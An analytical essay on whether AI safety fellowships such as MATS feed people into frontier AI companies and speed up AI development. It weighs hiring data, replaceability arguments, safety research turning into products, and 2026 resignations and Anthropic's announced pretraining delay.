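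The mentors a program recruits can also influence where its fellows go on to work. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows which organizations they wanted at a career fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd attributed this to many fellows working on subjects in which those companies had leading teams. In that cohort, 44% worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A commenter who worked in AI policy replied that people may pick such subjects because they want company jobs, and that MATS had chosen the mentors and fellows. ERA had recently shifted two-thirds of its places toward governance, which showed that a different mix was possible. Kidd said MATS had approached 25 governance and policy researchers for upcoming programs but found it hard to recruit enough mentors.

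Kidd also conceded that programs like MATS might contribute to people moving to the companies, where pay and working conditions were often better. Data from the same cohort give some reason to worry about which fellows go there. Mentors rated how much reducing AI risk motivated each fellow. Among fellows who scored 5 out of 10 or less, 63% had a mentor at a frontier company, compared with 27% of the rest. Kidd thought this was probably both because company mentors rated more harshly and because their projects attracted less committed people.

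### Comparing applicants near the admission line

A better way to measure a program's effect would be to compare the applicants it barely admitted with those it barely rejected, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would be misleading, because the fellows were stronger candidates to begin with and more companies would have wanted them anyway. But if a program scores its applicants and admits everyone above 80, those who scored 81 are probably much like those who scored 79. If the two groups' careers later diverge, the program is the likely cause.

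Suppose a program follows 100 applicants just above the admission cutoff and 100 just below it. Three years later, 20 of the admitted group and 12 of the rejected group work at frontier companies, so the program has raised the share by eight percentage points. But only three of the admitted group work on making AI more capable at those companies, compared with six of the rejected group. The program would have sent more people to frontier companies while reducing the number who do capabilities work there. Ellen and the program's organizers could both cite this result in their favor.

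A difference of eight people could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The same percentages would be unlikely to arise by chance with 400 people on each side of the cutoff, but most fellowships would have to combine several years of applicants to reach that number. Where mentors choose their own fellows, there is no single cutoff, so researchers would need every mentor's ranking. They would also have to look up where rejected applicants work rather than survey them, since people a program turned down have little reason to help it.

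Applicants rejected by one fellowship can enter another. In Clay's data, 21.5% of alumni had done at least one other program, and 20% of ERA fellows went on to another one. If half of the applicants just below MATS's cutoff found places elsewhere, comparing them with those just above it would measure MATS's effect relative to other programs, not the effect of the whole pipeline. The comparison also wouldn't reveal much about the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection and may be the people the companies want most.

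Even with these limits, this comparison would be much better evidence than anyone has now. The programs already have the applications and scores. Clay says several fellowship leaders strongly want to know how much their fellows' careers differ from what would have happened without the fellowship, but no fellowship appears to have published such a comparison.

### Fewer openings for beginners

Past destinations may be a poor guide to where the next fellows will go, because at least one company has changed whom it hires. In October 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior staff made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires as AI agents took on more work. Junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all staff in technical departments, according to Wallstreetcn's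 *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. About a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

These percentages are shares of technical hires, and Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. If technical hiring also tripled, 9% of the new total is as many junior hires as 27% of the old one. Beginners may therefore have about as many openings at Anthropic as before, with most of the growth going to experienced people. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience because the "returns on intuition" had become much greater.

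Anthropic sells the tools that it says made these changes possible, and it published the study while preparing to list its shares. Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). That is good reason to be cautious about how much of the shift AI caused, but less reason to doubt the hiring numbers. The trend also extends beyond one company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations stayed stable, and the result held without technology firms.

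Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Few people do a research fellowship to prepare for such work, but some of the jobs involve technical work for customers that a former fellow could do. An alumnus who took one would help the company sell more AI, even without working on new models.

More fellows are now competing for the junior research jobs that remain, especially as MATS moves to three cohorts a year. Nonprofits and governments could hire the people the companies turn down, if they have the money. The companies could also use fellowships as long trials in place of junior jobs, as Anthropic already does to some extent with its own. None of the hiring figures separate safety teams from other technical staff, so the odds for beginners in safety may be better or worse than the overall figures.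 If the companies do come to prefer experienced researchers, many alumni will join them only after several years at a nonprofit or a government institute, and a survey taken a year after the fellowship will not count them as company hires.

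## Whether safety-minded hires speed up AI development

A safety-minded person can speed up AI development by taking a job at an AI company that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone less capable, or by doing safety research that also makes models more useful. The same person might also slow development by changing the company's decisions. Critics and defenders of taking these jobs disagree about how large each effect is.

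### Would someone else do the job?

The effect of turning down a job at an AI company depends on how the company hires. Defenders of taking these jobs often say that refusing changes little because someone else will accept. For illustration, if a company has a fixed number of posts and the next candidate is 10% less productive, hiring the first candidate gains it a tenth of a worker's output. If it hires everyone who is good enough, the next candidate gets a job too, and the first adds a whole worker's output.

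If a rival with open posts hires the candidate who loses out, AI companies as a group gain a whole worker, even though the first company gains only the equivalent of a tenth of one.

| How the company hires | What the next candidate does | Gain to the company | Gain to all AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of posts | Leaves the industry | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed number of posts | Joins a rival with room | 0.1 | 1 |
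| Everyone good enough | Gets a job there too | 1 | 1 |

Companies growing this fast are closer to the bottom row. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, which it couldn't have done with a fixed number of posts, and the salaries suggest that good researchers are scarce. An experienced researcher who joins probably adds most of one worker to the workforce the company would otherwise have had. Beginners are easier to replace, since junior people made up only 9% of Anthropic's technical hires in 2026 and thousands apply to the fellowships. But someone who was replaceable when hired can be leading a team two years later.

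The argument that someone else would have filled the job is weaker for a program than for an individual, because the program may have trained the next candidate too. Suppose the ten best applicants for a post all came through fellowships, and the eleventh, who didn't, is 40% less productive. Any one of the ten can say that their choice hardly matters, since one of the other nine could take the job. But without the fellowships the company would have hired the eleventh, so the programs together gave it an extra 40% of a worker's output.

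Replaceability also reduces the good a person does by taking a safety job. If the runner-up is nearly as capable, taking the job adds only a little safety research. Someone who uses replaceability to excuse a capabilities job therefore needs a reason why safety jobs are different. One reason may be that the runner-up for a safety job cares much less about the risks, but that has to be true of the actual candidates.

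Even hires who add to the workforce, rather than fill jobs others would have taken, may not speed up AI development much. Clay estimated that about 30 alumni of nine fellowships worked at frontier companies outside safety teams. If all 30 do capabilities work, nobody would have replaced them, and 3,000 other people do such work (an invented figure), the alumni add 1% to the workforce. If progress sped up in proportion, the companies would finish a year's work three or four days early. Clay may have found only a third of the alumni, which would bring the figure to about 11 days. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers need computing power and hiring doesn't add any. It could also be much larger if one of the 30 mattered as much as Dario Amodei or Alec Radford did at OpenAI.

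### Does safety research make models more capable?

For alumni on safety teams, the worry is that their research helps the company's products. The best evidence that this can happen is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, based on about 900 human judgments of which of two clips looked better. They were working on the safety problem of how to give a machine goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained in much the same way.

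A safety technique had therefore made a small model more useful to customers than a huge one. It is harder to say how much sooner chatbots arrived as a result. Without human feedback, developers would probably have taught models to follow instructions by training them only on written examples of good answers. People in OpenAI's tests liked the results of that method less, so the first successful chatbot might have been worse or arrived later, but someone would very likely still have built one.

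A grant evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects working on catastrophic risks, argued in 2023 that the overwhelming majority of people from the AI safety community who had advanced AI capabilities had been trying to. For example, the evaluator said GPT-3 was not a by-product of alignment research. The only exception the evaluator could think of was applied work on human feedback, and they were unsure how much difference the community had made there.

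The evaluator also guessed that research aimed directly at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that only touches on it by chance. By that estimate, ten safety researchers whose work has some bearing on capabilities would advance them about as much as one researcher hired to do so. This guess describes the typical project, but most of the harm may come from rare ones. For example, hundreds of alignment papers could do nothing for AI products before one leads to another ChatGPT.

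The history of OpenAI's language models also makes the evaluator's distinction less reassuring. In 2019 Amodei explained that OpenAI wanted a language model good enough to hold a real conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. Amodei and other safety researchers then trained a series of larger models, ending with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. This was capabilities work, as the evaluator says, but people concerned about safety did it, partly for safety reasons. If such people usually speed up AI this way, counting the side effects of safety papers will miss most of their effect. The number of alumni who move into capabilities work, including those who start on a safety team, matters more.

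Some safety-minded people may join AI companies because they lack other options. The evaluator knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams simply because they wanted some job security and a role close to safety work. The evaluator also suspected that many of the applicants the fund had to turn down would have been less likely to join an AI company if they had received a grant. The evaluator had turned down an offer from Anthropic, but had an obvious stake in the fund's work. Safety funding has also grown a great deal since 2023. Still, if the evaluator is right, closing a fellowship or cutting grants to its alumni could lead more people to join the companies.

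Critics expect other kinds of safety research to end up in products too. For example, engineers could use a test meant to detect dangerous abilities as a training target. But human feedback remains the clearest example of safety research ending up in products.

Safety research can also give a company a reason to build stronger models. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that the company's ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology." He listed a shortage of computing power and a botched pretraining run among the things that could go wrong. A safety researcher who believes this may also want the capabilities teams to succeed.

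### The case for influence from inside

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith gave unusually detailed reasons for joining Anthropic. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years researching AI risk at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the pipeline's main funder. The account doesn't mention any training program.

Carlsmith's new job was to help write the document that describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Carlsmith acknowledged an important objection, that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, however well written. But badly chosen instructions could also be disastrous, and Carlsmith expected to learn how AI companies really work after years of writing about them from a distance.

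Carlsmith thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less confident than he would have liked. AI companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, credibly sharing evidence of it, and backing regulation. He expected these to outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race. But his decision to work there didn't depend on that judgment, because a person can do good at a company that does harm overall. He knew people who seemed to be doing so at much worse employers.

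Carlsmith only partly answered several other objections. He accepted that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent, but joined because he thought this particular work was best done there. To stay free to speak, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He planned to manage his finances so that he could easily leave. To avoid seeming to endorse the company, he wrote that AI of the kind Anthropic builds has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race.

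Promising software engineers often ask one critic of AI company jobs for advice, and the critic always tells them not to join. The critic argues that a new employee could steer a company only by reaching a position of influence without absorbing the company's outlook, then pushing against its commercial interests and surviving the backlash. Safety-minded people already tried this at OpenAI, and many left. The critic also expects little from whistleblowers, because companies will show their most sensitive information only to senior staff, a whistleblower can usually act only once, and no single piece of evidence may ever convince outsiders.

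The critic also rejects the idea that engineers need a job at one of these companies to gain experience. In the critic's view, anyone these companies would hire is already good enough to do useful research elsewhere, and they are needed more in policy work.

Readers of the critic's essay objected that a company with no alignment researchers could hardly build aligned AI. One said that raising the chance of success from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another answered that the same person might also help the company move faster, leaving researchers at nonprofits less time to solve the problem, and that the harm to the nonprofits' chances could outweigh the gain. Both replies are reasonable, and choosing between them depends on whether the companies are at all likely to build aligned AI, because someone who puts that chance near zero will see only the harm.

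Carlsmith's arguments are hard to apply to a typical fellow. He had a public record of his views and the standing to negotiate the right to keep expressing them. A 23-year-old in a first research job has neither, and would probably find it harder to leave.

### Resignations and doubts in 2026

Jacob Coxon tested some of these predictions in September 2026 by publicly resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and most recently on Anthropic's pretraining team (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). He said that staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were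 racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that competitive pressure would eventually make it cut corners. His post had over 115 million views within days, though he lacked the seniority and striking evidence that the critic had expected whistleblowers to need.

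Two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account and have stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead who has mentored many MATS fellows, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

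*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon was not solely responsible for those calls. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist had endorsed a slower pace just before Coxon's post. Nolan also reported that OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. The employees had changed the public debate but had not yet changed the companies' plans to build stronger models.

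People listened to Coxon partly because he had spent three years helping to train these models, so he gained some of his influence by contributing to AI development. Neither Nolan nor Axios mentions a safety program in his background, so his case is evidence about what insiders can do, not about the pipelines.

The same is true of Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about two years later. Zarkesh first did reinforcement learning research, teaching models to operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) doesn't mention a safety program either, but it explains how concern about safety can lead people to speed up AI. Zarkesh argues that anyone who thinks Anthropic is the company most likely to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises easier to justify. According to Zarkesh,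 Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to think it desirable to push toward self-improving AI.

Zarkesh now believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race. Zarkesh recognized the extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving, which supports the critics' warning about how working at a company affects people's judgment. A former employee may have new biases, and Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, including for moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. But the letter is useful evidence that a company's reputation for safety can help it recruit people to build its models, since Zarkesh joined largely because of Anthropic's concern for safety and then did capabilities work.

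Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, sees the same attraction as a force for good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, rivals nearly always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety-minded recruits can improve the companies they turn down. He concedes that this works better when Anthropic leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is pushing its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for the company.

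By late November, doubts inside the companies had spread well beyond a few people who quit. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many had come through safety programs. The report shows that worried people work at these companies, but not whether they have any power there.

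### The six-week delay

Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons were to better protect the model's files and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

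Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. Anthropic was delaying one training run while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported their model's median estimate that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland thought the estimate slightly too low. The 30 alumni in the earlier example would save the companies about the same amount of time in a year.

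Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI increasingly took over its research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. By that estimate, an employee who helped bring about one such rule could easily offset the work of many colleagues who sped up AI development.

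Nobody has shown that employees caused the delay. It followed months of pressure from politicians and the public as well as staff, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. He began worrying about AI risk long before most of today's fellows entered the field, so he might have made the same decision without them.

Readers on LessWrong wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, an employee would blow the whistle. That is true only if Anthropic employs people who would notice and be willing to say so.
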